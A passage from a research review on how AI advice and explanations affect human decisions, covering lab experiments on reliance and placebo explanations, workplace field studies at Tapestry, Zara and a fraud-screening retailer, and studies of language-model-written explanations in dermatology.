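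HU-5's F1 in that condition was probably close to the AI's 0.74. If so, the other seven averaged about 0.56, compared with the published average of 0.58 for all eight. That 0.02 difference is half the gap between black-box and transparent assistance given from the start.

### A better design

A new study could keep the professional scorers, the clinical recordings and the unaided first pass, and rotate the recordings between displays. Each person could score one hour of sleep from each of twelve patients instead of three hours from each of four. This would be somewhat less realistic, but the results would depend less on any one patient.

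To separate the effect of explanations from that of confidence information, the study could compare three displays, all in a later check. The basic display would show only the AI's suggestions. The confidence display would add the confidence curve, the threshold and the most likely start. The full display would also include the explanations.

| | Patients 1–4 | Patients 5–8 | Patients 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
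| First third of scorers | Basic | Confidence | Full |
| Second third of scorers | Confidence | Full | Basic |
| Last third of scorers | Full | Basic | Confidence |

Every recording would appear with every display, so a recording that is easy to score would help all three equally. The order of the displays would vary within each group. The main result would be the change in each scorer's F1 from the unaided pass to the final answer, not divided by the AI's score. Scorers would have the same time with each display, and those with the basic display would also have to review every suggestion.

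Another option is to show everyone the same cases in every condition, with long breaks to make the cases harder to remember. In *Improving traumatic fracture detection on radiographs with artificial intelligence support*, readers examined 340 cases, half with AI and half without, and swapped the halves after at least four weeks. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four conditions at least a month apart. Two of the conditions differed only in whether the AI drew a box around the suspected problem, a single change of the kind the sleep study lacked. But the condition with boxes always came last, so practice could have affected its results.

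The reference standard should come from independent experts who aren't being tested, which *G4 & the balanced metric family* describes as a common approach in trials of medical devices. For arousals, several outside experts should label each recording, because a single expert's habits would influence the labels too much. Arousals have no equivalent of the check in *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, where researchers could score readers by whether each patient had cancer within two years.

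Eight scorers would still be too few to detect a benefit as small as the average Haag found for explanations over advice alone. Recruiting enough professionals would be difficult. Many of the experts Kraft and colleagues approached declined, mainly because they feared that AI would replace them or that the study would make their expertise public.

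## Experiments on how study design changes the answer

In the sleep study, the choice of recordings and reference standard could account for much of the apparent benefit of transparency. Other researchers have deliberately varied the task, the pay or the timing of the advice to see whether this changed how useful explanations seemed.

### Guessing the AI's answer

In some studies of explanations, participants predict the AI's answer instead of making a decision themselves. Researchers call this a proxy task because it stands in for the real one. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether proxy tasks lead to the same conclusions as real decisions.

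The study used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The AI was right about 18 of the meals. In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and most of them could see the AI's answer. Explanations were either a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised or four photographs of meals it had classed as similar. Everyone who got explanations saw one kind for half the meals and the other kind for the rest.

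| | Ingredient list | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: share who trusted this AI more | 42% | 58% |
| Proxy task: share who preferred it | 38% | 62% |
| Proxy task: AI's answer guessed correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Real task: share who trusted this AI more | 65% | 35% |
| Real task: share who preferred it | 63% | 37% |
| Real task: agreed with the AI | about 74% | about 68% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
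| Real task: correct when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

The agreement figures follow from the published accuracies, since each question had only two possible answers.

People who guessed the AI's answers preferred the similar meals, while people who made real decisions preferred the ingredient lists. The proxy task also didn't show that people would catch more of the AI's mistakes with one explanation than with the other. Ratings from the real task would have been even more misleading, because people trusted the ingredient lists more but caught fewer mistakes with them. Total accuracy was about the same with both, since the AI was usually right.

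Buçinca and colleagues think the reversal has to do with effort. Nobody can predict the AI's answer without studying the explanation, and people rated the ingredient lists as more demanding in that proxy task. Someone judging a meal can skip the explanation and go along with the AI. The researchers also had 11 people do the real task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as in the proxy task. Having to talk may have made them study the explanations, but such a small group, mostly graduate students, could have differed from the online participants for other reasons.

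The apartment experiments had a similar result, since being able to predict the two-fact model didn't improve people's own estimates.

The real task also included a black-box group, which scored 68%, compared with 74% for people with explanations. This benefit is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.02 suggests, because the black-box group had only 19 people and the test treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. However, the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

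### Explanations with nothing in them

An explanation might change people's behaviour regardless of its content. In a well-known experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copier. When the request was small, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason and 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information.

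In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same idea on a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones that included the app's confidence, and ten saw placebo explanations, for example that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

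Nobody without explanations chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did. People also gave the app similar trust ratings with placebo and real explanations, and mostly lower ones with none. But with groups this small, a split as uneven as none against four would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The placebo told users that the recommended meal would give them the best result, and the four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result. That promise may have persuaded them more than the presence of an explanation.

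Other experiments suggest that a bad explanation can also put people off. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. The effect of an empty explanation therefore varies, and may depend on how sensible the explanation looks.

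Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews best illustrates what a placebo group could add to a black-box comparison. Without the group that saw random highlights, a reader would naturally credit the whole 10-point gain from heatmaps to the information they revealed, instead of only 3 points of it.

*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) distinguishes placebo studies, which compare a placebo with a baseline, from placebo-controlled studies, which compare a placebo with a working system. An experiment on explanations needs both comparisons, so it should have one group that gets advice alone, one that gets advice with a placebo explanation and one that gets advice with a real explanation. Telling participants to be sceptical doesn't replace the placebo group. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), people performed better and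 responded faster with a fake AI system even after the researchers had told them to expect poor results.

A good placebo explanation is hard to make because it should match the real one in length, format and apparent confidence without misleading anyone. Empty sentences can meet these conditions, but a random heatmap on a circuit board would direct workers to the wrong place. Comparing the real heatmap with a random one would therefore overstate the real one's benefit.

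### When checking is worth the effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they stand to gain, so many won't check an explanation if that takes as much work as doing the task. The paper tests this in five studies with a total of 731 people.

Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was usually right about 80% of the time. As in Fok and Weld's example, the explanation was the AI's route, drawn on the maze. The route passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

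The first study had 340 people and mazes of three sizes. On the small and medium mazes (10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares), people accepted wrong answers about as often with the route as without it. On the large ones (50 × 50), the route reduced overreliance and, in an unplanned analysis, also raised accuracy. The explanation was equally sound in every maze, but it saved enough work to make a difference only in the large ones. A researcher who used only small mazes would have concluded that explanations don't reduce overreliance.

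The format of the explanation mattered too. Another 170 people got the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which contained the same information but was tedious to follow. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the route drawn, and about as many as people with no explanation. In a small exploratory study, the researchers made mistakes obvious by colouring the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

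To test the effect of reward, the researchers gave 114 people large mazes and paid them 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. If an AI is right 80% of the time, someone who always follows it earns 80% of the possible bonus. Checking its answers can earn them at most the other 20%, an average of 0.2 cents per maze at the lower rate and 10 cents at the higher one. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers at the higher rate. This result combines people who saw the route and people who didn't, so it indicates that higher pay makes people more careful, but not that it makes explanations more effective.

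In the last study, 76 people chose between a fixed reward of 100 credits without the route and a smaller reward with it. They valued explanations more when these saved them more work. On average, they gave up about 17 more credits for the route on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for a written one.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that this explains some earlier failures. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, judging a review may have been so easy that an explanation saved no effort, while checking the arguments for the law-school answers took about as much work as working through the questions. This account is plausible and fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification. But the maze explanations were unusually good because they exposed every mistake. The result probably doesn't extend to explanations that people can't use to confirm the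 answer, like the three facts in the glaucoma experiment, even if the stakes are high.

### Deciding before the advice appears

People may also think harder if they have to commit to an answer first. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested several ways of presenting an algorithm's predictions to people on Mechanical Turk. Some participants made their own prediction before they saw the algorithm's and could then revise it, while others saw an explanation. Those who predicted first performed best.

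*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared this approach with two other "cognitive forcing functions", design features that interrupt quick, intuitive judgement. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour, with about ten options for each choice. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, suggested an answer and explained how much each replacement would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste.

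Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of them also saw the AI's confidence. The forcing designs made people decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button if they wanted to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Explained advice at once | Explained advice with forced thinking |
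|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated from the other rows) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

When the AI was wrong, forced thinking reduced overreliance on this choice from 64% to 48% of cases. Total accuracy barely changed, apparently because people also used the AI's correct advice less. When the AI was wrong, people forced to think still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment gives no evidence that deciding first works better than simply waiting.

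Every design with AI included an explanation, so the experiment tests ways of presenting explained advice, not whether explanations help. But it does reveal a possible confound in comparisons where only people with transparent assistance have to wait or answer first, because the extra thinking could produce a difference unrelated to the explanation.

The researchers report that people liked the forcing designs less, but the evidence is mixed. Participants rated them as significantly more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). Average trust and preference were also lower, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The evidence is clearer that people who trusted and preferred their design more did worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its design by user ratings could therefore end up with the one in which users miss the most AI errors.

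The drop in ratings came mainly from people who enjoy demanding mental work. They trusted and preferred the forcing designs significantly less, but also benefited more from them on the full task of choosing both ingredients. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose from 2% to 11%, while other people's rose from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the easier choice of which ingredient to remove, both groups improved by a similar amount.

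Another way to make people think is to withhold the recommendation and show only the evidence for and against each answer. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 375 people in Germany. Each estimated the probability that four individuals earned more than the median income, for a bonus of up to £6. The Brier score measures the error of such estimates:

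Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the person earned more than the median and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| What people saw | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| AI's probability | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| AI's probability and the evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
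| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

People with black-box assistance scored best and those who could request evidence scored worst, but the differences could be due to chance, partly because each person made only four estimates. The groups with evidence took significantly longer. Kornowicz notes that an earlier experiment on house prices by Le and colleagues found that this kind of evidence improved decisions. That experiment showed some evidence by default, had no group without AI and used a more subjective task, and any of these differences could explain why the results differ.

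### Whether people read the explanations

An explanation can't improve a decision if nobody reads it, a problem that Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) discovered by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*. Their 283 participants predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with the AI's answer. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. Each group saw either no explanation or one of three kinds: highlights on the student's data, a bar chart or a text.

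To catch careless participants, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the bar-chart and text explanations. The instruction was to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of the people who saw this explanation, 87% didn't follow the instruction, even though they had all passed an ordinary attention check in the questionnaire.

The 87% may still have read some explanations. The instruction appeared with the easiest student, where everyone had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed with them, so they had little reason to read on. Some may also have noticed the instruction and ignored it because it told them to give an answer they knew was wrong. The researchers concluded that the test was a poor measure of whether people took the task seriously. Participants who answered quickly were about as accurate as those who took their time.

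The viewing times are better evidence. People spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in 45% of cases. They spent about half as long on it when it agreed with their first answer as when it didn't. If people mostly read explanations when the AI contradicts them, explanations can affect few decisions in an experiment full of easy cases. The average effect measured could then be close to zero even if explanations help when people read them.

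Longer explanations held people's attention longer and seemed more persuasive. When the AI disagreed with someone, the odds that they changed their answer were 6.5 times as high with a text explanation as with none, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart. These estimates are very imprecise (the first could plausibly be from 2 to 22). The researchers also tested the text and bar chart in a second round with a different AI, so the comparison with people who saw no explanation isn't properly randomized.

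In a smaller study, *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) asked some participants reflective questions about the AI's advice on diabetes meal plans to make them engage with it more deeply. The questions didn't significantly improve accuracy, but only 18 people got them.

### Agreement, trust and appropriate reliance

All these experiments depend on how researchers measure people's use of advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 measured accuracy, eight measured how often people agreed with the AI, and eight measured how often they switched to its answer. Agreement and switching both rise when people follow more bad advice, so neither can show that people rely on the AI appropriately, following it when it is right and not when it is wrong.

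Two newer measures cover only cases where the AI could change the result. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who starts out wrong adopts the AI's correct answer. Relative self-reliance is how often a person who starts out right keeps their answer when the AI is wrong. Ideally, both would be 100%.

In the student experiment, people changed their minds 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. Their relative AI reliance was therefore 48% and their relative self-reliance 66%. The two figures would add up to 100% if people switched at random. They add up to 114%, so people had a limited sense of when to switch.

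The text explanations show how agreement with the AI can mislead as a measure. Among people with no experience of AI, those who saw a text switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong, so the text made them change their minds almost regardless of whether they should. The text would look very successful if measured only by switching or by relative AI reliance (77%), but relative self-reliance was only 27%.

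Researchers also need to measure both overreliance and underreliance. Thirteen of the reviewed studies reported overreliance, but only eight reported underreliance. In the experiment on forced thinking, overreliance clearly fell but total accuracy hardly changed, which someone who looked only at overreliance would have missed.

Researchers don't all use the word "overreliance" the same way. When someone starts out wrong and adopts correct advice, most researchers call this appropriate or correct reliance, but Raees and Papangelis describe one scheme that labels it "beneficial over-reliance". Researchers also disagree about how to classify cases where the person and the AI were both right from the start. The traditional measure counts these as appropriate reliance although the advice changed nothing, so a study with many easy cases can report good reliance from people who never had to judge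 the AI.

Trust ratings measure something different from decision performance. Twenty of the 22 studies collected ratings, such as trust, confidence or usefulness, but in both food experiments, higher trust was associated with worse performance when the AI was wrong.

Measuring reliance can also change it. Researchers need a person's first answer to calculate relative AI reliance, but asking for one forces people to think before they see the AI's advice and may make them stubborn. In the student experiment, people who had spent longer on their first answer were less likely to give it up. Results from such studies may therefore not apply to a workplace where the AI's advice is on the screen from the beginning.

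### A checklist for study design

- Have people make the real decision. In the experiment on fat in meals, guessing the AI's answer reversed people's preference between two explanations.
- Report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, and don't use ratings in its place. In the same experiment, people caught fewer mistakes with the explanation they trusted more.
- Include a placebo explanation where a harmless one is possible. Random highlights produced 7 of the 10 points that heatmaps appeared to add on the hotel reviews.
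- Compare the effort of checking the explanation with the effort of doing the task alone. Drawn routes reduced overreliance in large mazes but not in small ones.
- Pay for accuracy and report the amount. People accepted fewer wrong answers about mazes for 50 cents than for 1 cent.
- Give every group the same time and the same chance to answer first. Forced thinking changed how people used identical explanations in the ingredient experiment.
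- Record how long people look at explanations, and analyse disagreements with the AI separately. In the student experiment, people spent about half as long on advice that agreed with them.
- Report how often people switch to right advice and how often they switch to wrong advice. For newcomers to AI in the student experiment, text explanations made both rates high.

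## Evidence from workplaces

In most of these experiments, participants were new to the AI and lost at most a small bonus if they decided badly. At work, people already have habits, targets and colleagues, and their mistakes cost their employer money. A few researchers have studied AI advice under these conditions, mainly in retail and in payment fraud.

### A readable rule and an opaque model

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at Tapestry, which owns the fashion brands Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman. Employees called allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. If they send too few, the store runs out and loses sales.

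For half of the decisions, allocators got recommendations from a weighted moving average of the previous three weeks' sales. Anyone can follow a rule of this kind. With invented weights of a half for the latest week, a third for the week before and a sixth for the earliest, a store that sold 12, 9 and 6 bags in those weeks would have an average of 6 + 3 + 1 = 10. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that nobody could follow in this way. Brown writes in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article for MIT's business school, that the model used 16 weeks of data, including promotions and holidays.

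DeStefano and colleagues studied allocators, the employees who decide how much stock to send to each store. When allocators felt very uncertain about what to do, they accepted more recommendations from an opaque model than from a readable rule, and their decisions turned out better. In those cases, stores ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and earned less revenue with the readable rule.

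To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten allocators, two managers and two developers. When the readable rule recommended something surprising, allocators tried to work out how it had gone wrong, made up a story that connected the sales figures to the recommendation, and then overruled it. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting, which means rejecting a readable algorithm's advice because you think you understand a complex process better than you do. Allocators couldn't troubleshoot the opaque model in this way because they couldn't see how it worked.

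This is the opposite of the usual worry that explanations make people trust AI too much. It also fits Agarwal and colleagues' finding that people ignored a confident AI mainly because they overrated their own judgment. But the researchers looked for an explanation only after getting a puzzling result, and interviews with ten decision-makers can suggest a cause more easily than confirm one.

### What else differed at Tapestry

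Like the two glaucoma models, the two systems differed in more than readability. The opaque model also had more data, so allocators may have done better with it simply because it gave better advice. DeStefano and colleagues respond that they compared it with a readable rule that performed at a similar level. If so, the quality of the advice can't easily explain the result.

However, two systems can be equally accurate on average and still make different mistakes. A three-week average will tend to recommend too much stock after a promotion and too little before a holiday. An allocator who knows the calendar can predict these errors, and might override the rule more often because its mistakes are easier to recognise. That would be a sensible use of transparency, much like the judge in Rudin's example who allows for what COMPAS leaves out. But it can't fully explain the overrides, because allocators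 who corrected only real mistakes should have done better with the readable rule, and they did worse.

Allocators also knew that their colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque model, a difference that similar performance doesn't control for. DeStefano and colleagues call this "social proofing the algorithm". People who are unsure what to do often follow others who seem to know more, so an allocator might accept a strange recommendation because respected peers had approved the system behind it. The researchers attribute the higher acceptance to peer involvement and opacity together, but because the same system had both, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Allocators might have accepted the readable rule just as often if their colleagues had tested it.

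Allocators may also have thought the rule was too crude. In *The risk of algorithm transparency*, Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues gave laboratory participants identical advice from algorithms that varied in complexity and transparency. Participants used the advice much less when they thought the algorithm was too simple for the task, but thinking it was too complex had no significant effect. If this happened at Tapestry, transparency did some harm, but only because it revealed a three-week average. Revealing how a more sophisticated model worked might not have done any harm.

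A cleaner test would use one model, show its workings for a random half of the decisions, and tell everyone the same thing about who built it. The apartment experiments came close, and seeing the model's weights didn't make people noticeably less willing to follow it. However, those participants weren't property experts, whereas the allocators knew their products and stores well enough to invent a plausible reason for overruling the rule. Overconfident troubleshooting may therefore be a problem mostly for people who know the work, but the Tapestry experiment alone can't establish that.

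### Old habits at Zara

Managers at the fashion chain Zara also overruled good advice, and researchers could see what they were doing instead. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied the prices that managers set during seven clearance sales. Before Zara introduced a pricing system, the managers' rule of thumb was to cut a price if the stock would otherwise outlast the sale, and to merge price groups so that they had fewer prices to set. The new system recommended the prices that would bring in the most revenue, even if some clothes stayed unsold.

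Zara's system for recommending clearance prices raised clearance revenue by 5.8% in a 2008 pilot in two countries. Yet in the winter 2010 sale, managers followed only 61.0% of its recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores, and 46.4% in countries where a franchise did. Managers often cut prices that the system recommended leaving unchanged. The median recommended cut was zero, while managers' median cut was about 20%.

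Managers behaved as if their job were still to clear stock, even though their bonuses depended on revenue, which gave them good reason to follow the system. For each extra week the stock would last, they were about one percentage point more likely to depart from the recommendation. Online participants who have never set a clearance price don't have this habit.

Zara then changed the screen twice. In summer 2011, it began showing managers their clearance revenue as a percentage of what the initial stock would have earned at full price. This had no significant effect on how often they followed the system. A year later, it added the manager's own figure for the same week the year before. A manager who sees 40% may not know whether that is good, but can tell that it is better than last year's 35%. After this change, the rate at which franchise managers followed the system rose by 9.5 points relative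 to the rate for managers of Zara's own stores.

Neither change revealed how the system chose its prices. The second made the managers' own results easier to interpret, so it is evidence for useful feedback, not for transparent assistance in the sense used here. The evidence also isn't strong. Zara changed the screen for everyone at once, so the researchers had to compare franchise managers with managers of Zara's own stores. The managers of Zara's own stores had helped to improve the system's interface and worked together at headquarters, which may be why they followed the system more often from the start. Franchise managers might have caught up without the new screen. Revenue also improved over the period, but without a randomised comparison nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to the new screen.

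Other research on inventory decisions supports the same conclusion. In the two field experiments in *Can Providing Algorithmic Performance Information Facilitate Humans' Inventory Ordering Behaviors?*, managers placed better orders when they had information about how well the algorithm had performed. This information did not explain how the algorithm works.

An explanation could strengthen a bad habit. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* describes staff who, after a product sells out, order less of it than an automated system proposes. The researchers attribute this to censorship bias, in which people treat recorded sales as a measure of demand even though sales were low because the shelf was empty. If the system explained its proposal by listing recent sales, staff might feel more confident in their mistake.

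### Fraud analysts and the price of a mistake

Unlike the retail studies, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) compared the same model with and without explanations. A large online retailer used the model to score each purchase for fraud risk, from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approved purchases below 500 and rejected those above 617. Human analysts reviewed most of the rest.

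Three professional analysts reviewed past purchases as they would in their normal work. About 15% of the purchases were fraudulent. The analysts could approve a purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. The explanations listed the six facts that had most affected the score, according to one of three common methods (TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter or LIME). Two further conditions had placebo explanations, which listed either random facts or plainly irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. Each condition had 500 purchases.

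To measure what mistakes cost the retailer, the researchers calculated

share of revenue lost = (0.8 × B + 3 × F) / (4 × L),

where B is the value of legitimate purchases that analysts blocked, F the value of fraud they approved, and L the value of all legitimate purchases. The 4 includes the purchases a customer will make in future, which the researchers valued at three times the current one. A blocked customer has a 50% chance of not completing the purchase and a 10% chance of never returning, which gives 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8. Approving a fraud costs three times its value, because the retailer loses the goods, pays fees and attracts more fraud. These weights are estimates, based partly on conversations with the analysts. They make a missed $100 fraud cost $300 and a wrongly blocked $100 purchase $80.

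| What analysts saw | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Revenue lost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79 seconds |
| Details and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51 seconds |
| With TreeSHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67 seconds |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 66 seconds |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 58 seconds |
| With random facts | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56 seconds |
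| With irrelevant facts | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62 seconds |

The score alone raised accuracy by 5.6 points, but it hardly reduced the revenue lost, because most of the mistakes it prevented were the cheaper kind, blocking good customers. It also saved 28 seconds per purchase. Each referral to a senior colleague counted as ten extra minutes, so about 22 of those seconds came from fewer referrals.

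Explanations did not significantly improve any of these measures, and analysts were significantly slower with two of the three explanation methods than with the score alone. Analysts using LIME had the highest accuracy but also lost the most revenue, so choosing by accuracy alone would have favored the method that looked worst for the retailer. These differences in accuracy and revenue could be due to chance. Each condition had only about 75 frauds, too few to tell whether explanations made analysts miss more of them.

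The analysts said they were certain of 24% of their decisions when they saw the score alone, and of 27% to 36% when they saw explanations from the three real methods. They also noticed that the placebo explanations were poor, and rated the information on the screen much lower when they saw them. Yet they lost about as much revenue with real explanations as with placebos.

### How the earlier fraud study differed

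*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier, less realistic experiment with the same three analysts. Half of the purchases were fraudulent, the analysts could only approve or decline, and the researchers measured accuracy without regard to money. Accuracy was 62.0% with the purchase details alone, 51.0% when the score was added, and between 56.5% and 59.7% when explanations were added as well. The score seemed to reduce accuracy, and explanations seemed to recover part of the loss.

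Jesus and colleagues reported that the earlier gain from explanations was not statistically significant, but Amarasinghe and colleagues describe it as significant and present their own result as a dramatic reversal. The score condition in the earlier experiment had only 200 purchases, so its accuracy could have been low partly by luck, which would have made any later condition look like a recovery. Neither experiment shows that explanations made these analysts more accurate.

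The conclusion about the score did change, because the score seemed harmful in the first experiment and helpful in the second. One likely reason is that analysts were used to much less fraud, so they approved too many purchases when half were fraudulent. But the researchers changed several things at once, so they can't tell which one mattered.

The second experiment also has weaknesses. All three analysts went through the conditions in the same order, with the explanations last. One analyst said they worked faster once they stopped using explanations that made no sense. At least some checked the explanations more carefully than they would have in live work, which may account for part of the delay. The analysts also saw mostly purchases for which the model's predictions were uncertain, and its explanations may be least helpful in those cases.

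### Why there is so little workplace evidence

Even these studies captured only some of the ways work differs from a laboratory. At Tapestry the stockouts and lost sales were real, but the fraud analysts reviewed old purchases, which one of them found less stressful than the job itself. At Zara, social pressure may also have mattered. When managers at headquarters had more prices to set, they departed from the system more often, whereas franchise managers, who worked apart from each other, departed from it slightly less. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca speculate that the headquarters managers felt a need to prove themselves in front of their peers, a pressure that would be unlikely to show up in a laboratory study with anonymous participants.

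Studies like these are rare partly because there are so few people to study. Only three fraud analysts were available for this work, so the researchers had to randomise purchases instead of people. Companies also limit what researchers can change. Jesus and colleagues did not have permission to alter the retailer's model, so they could not test an inherently interpretable one. The first two stages covered only 200 purchases each, partly because the analysts had limited time. Confidentiality is another obstacle, since Zara disguised some of its data and the retailer stayed anonymous.

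Real decisions are also hard to score. A retailer that blocks a purchase may never learn whether the customer was honest, and a store that runs out of bags can't record how many more it would have sold.

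## Explanations and reasoning written by language models

The systems at Zara and Tapestry recommended prices and quantities, and the fraud analysts saw a score with a list of facts. A language model can instead write a paragraph justifying its answer, and that paragraph can be as fluent for a wrong answer as for a right one.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes three qualities of explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, faithful if it reflects how the model produced its answer, and useful if it helps people reach a goal, such as making a better decision. Language models are very good at writing plausible explanations, but these may not be faithful or useful.

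The title of a 2024 paper by Si, Goyal and colleagues states the practical consequence: *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. Later experiments have found this pattern in some groups of readers but not in others.

### Skin photographs and the public

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how AI help affected 623 people without medical training. Each person judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole, once with the AI's help and once without. The AI classified ten of the 12 correctly. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others got a heatmap, similar photographs or a written explanation. The table shows how much the AI's help changed accuracy, in percentage points.

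| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations produced the largest gain when the AI was right (4.8 points over the AI's answer alone) and the largest loss when it was wrong (6.5 points). By the earlier formula for team accuracy, these effects would cancel if the AI were right about 58% of the time (6.5 / 11.3), assuming that people responded to a weaker AI in the same way. This AI was right 83% of the time, so the explanations raised accuracy by 2.9 points overall, a difference that could be due to chance. The loss on wrong answers was statistically significant.

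The AI mistakenly labeled one irregular but harmless mole as melanoma. The researchers had a separate language model, GPT-4V, explain each answer, and for this one it wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Doctors do look for asymmetry as a sign of melanoma, and this mole was somewhat asymmetrical, so the explanation would have seemed right to anyone who checked the photograph. Xu and colleagues report that the explanations rarely included invented symptoms and more often cited a real criterion that the photograph met only partly or unclearly.

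Three dermatologists also rated how correct the explanations were and how well they supported a diagnosis. When the AI was right, people did about 12 points better with a poor written explanation than with a poor heatmap. People seem to have followed the text without being able to judge its quality. The researchers note that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so more cautious text might have persuaded people less.

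### Whether doctors resist bad explanations

Xu and colleagues ran a second experiment with 153 primary care physicians, who had to name the disease in each photograph instead of choosing between two options. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

| | Members of the public | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 69.7% | 11.5% |
| Change with answer and confidence | +4.8 points | +25.8 points |
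| Change with written explanation | +7.7 points | +17.7 points |
| Change when the AI was wrong | Large losses with every kind of help | Almost none |
| Effect of written explanations on how well confidence matched correctness | Worse when the AI was wrong | Better than without AI |

The physicians gained less from a written explanation than from the bare answer, although the difference could be due to chance. Their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right, with a correlation of 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. That comparison combines the effects of the explanation and the advice, but written explanations also made confidence a better guide when the AI was wrong, while the other kinds of help made it a worse one.

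The researchers describe the physicians as resilient to the AI's mistakes. However, without help the physicians named the right disease in only about one photograph in nine, so they had few correct answers that wrong advice could change. A member of the public who was right 70% of the time had many more.

A comparison with 320 medical students avoids part of this problem, because the students did the same task as the physicians. Xu and colleagues classified people as "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right, and found that a somewhat higher share of students than physicians fit this description. But the measure reflects a lack of skill as well as a tendency to defer to the AI, because someone who rejects the AI's wrong answer and then names another wrong disease also counts as deferential.

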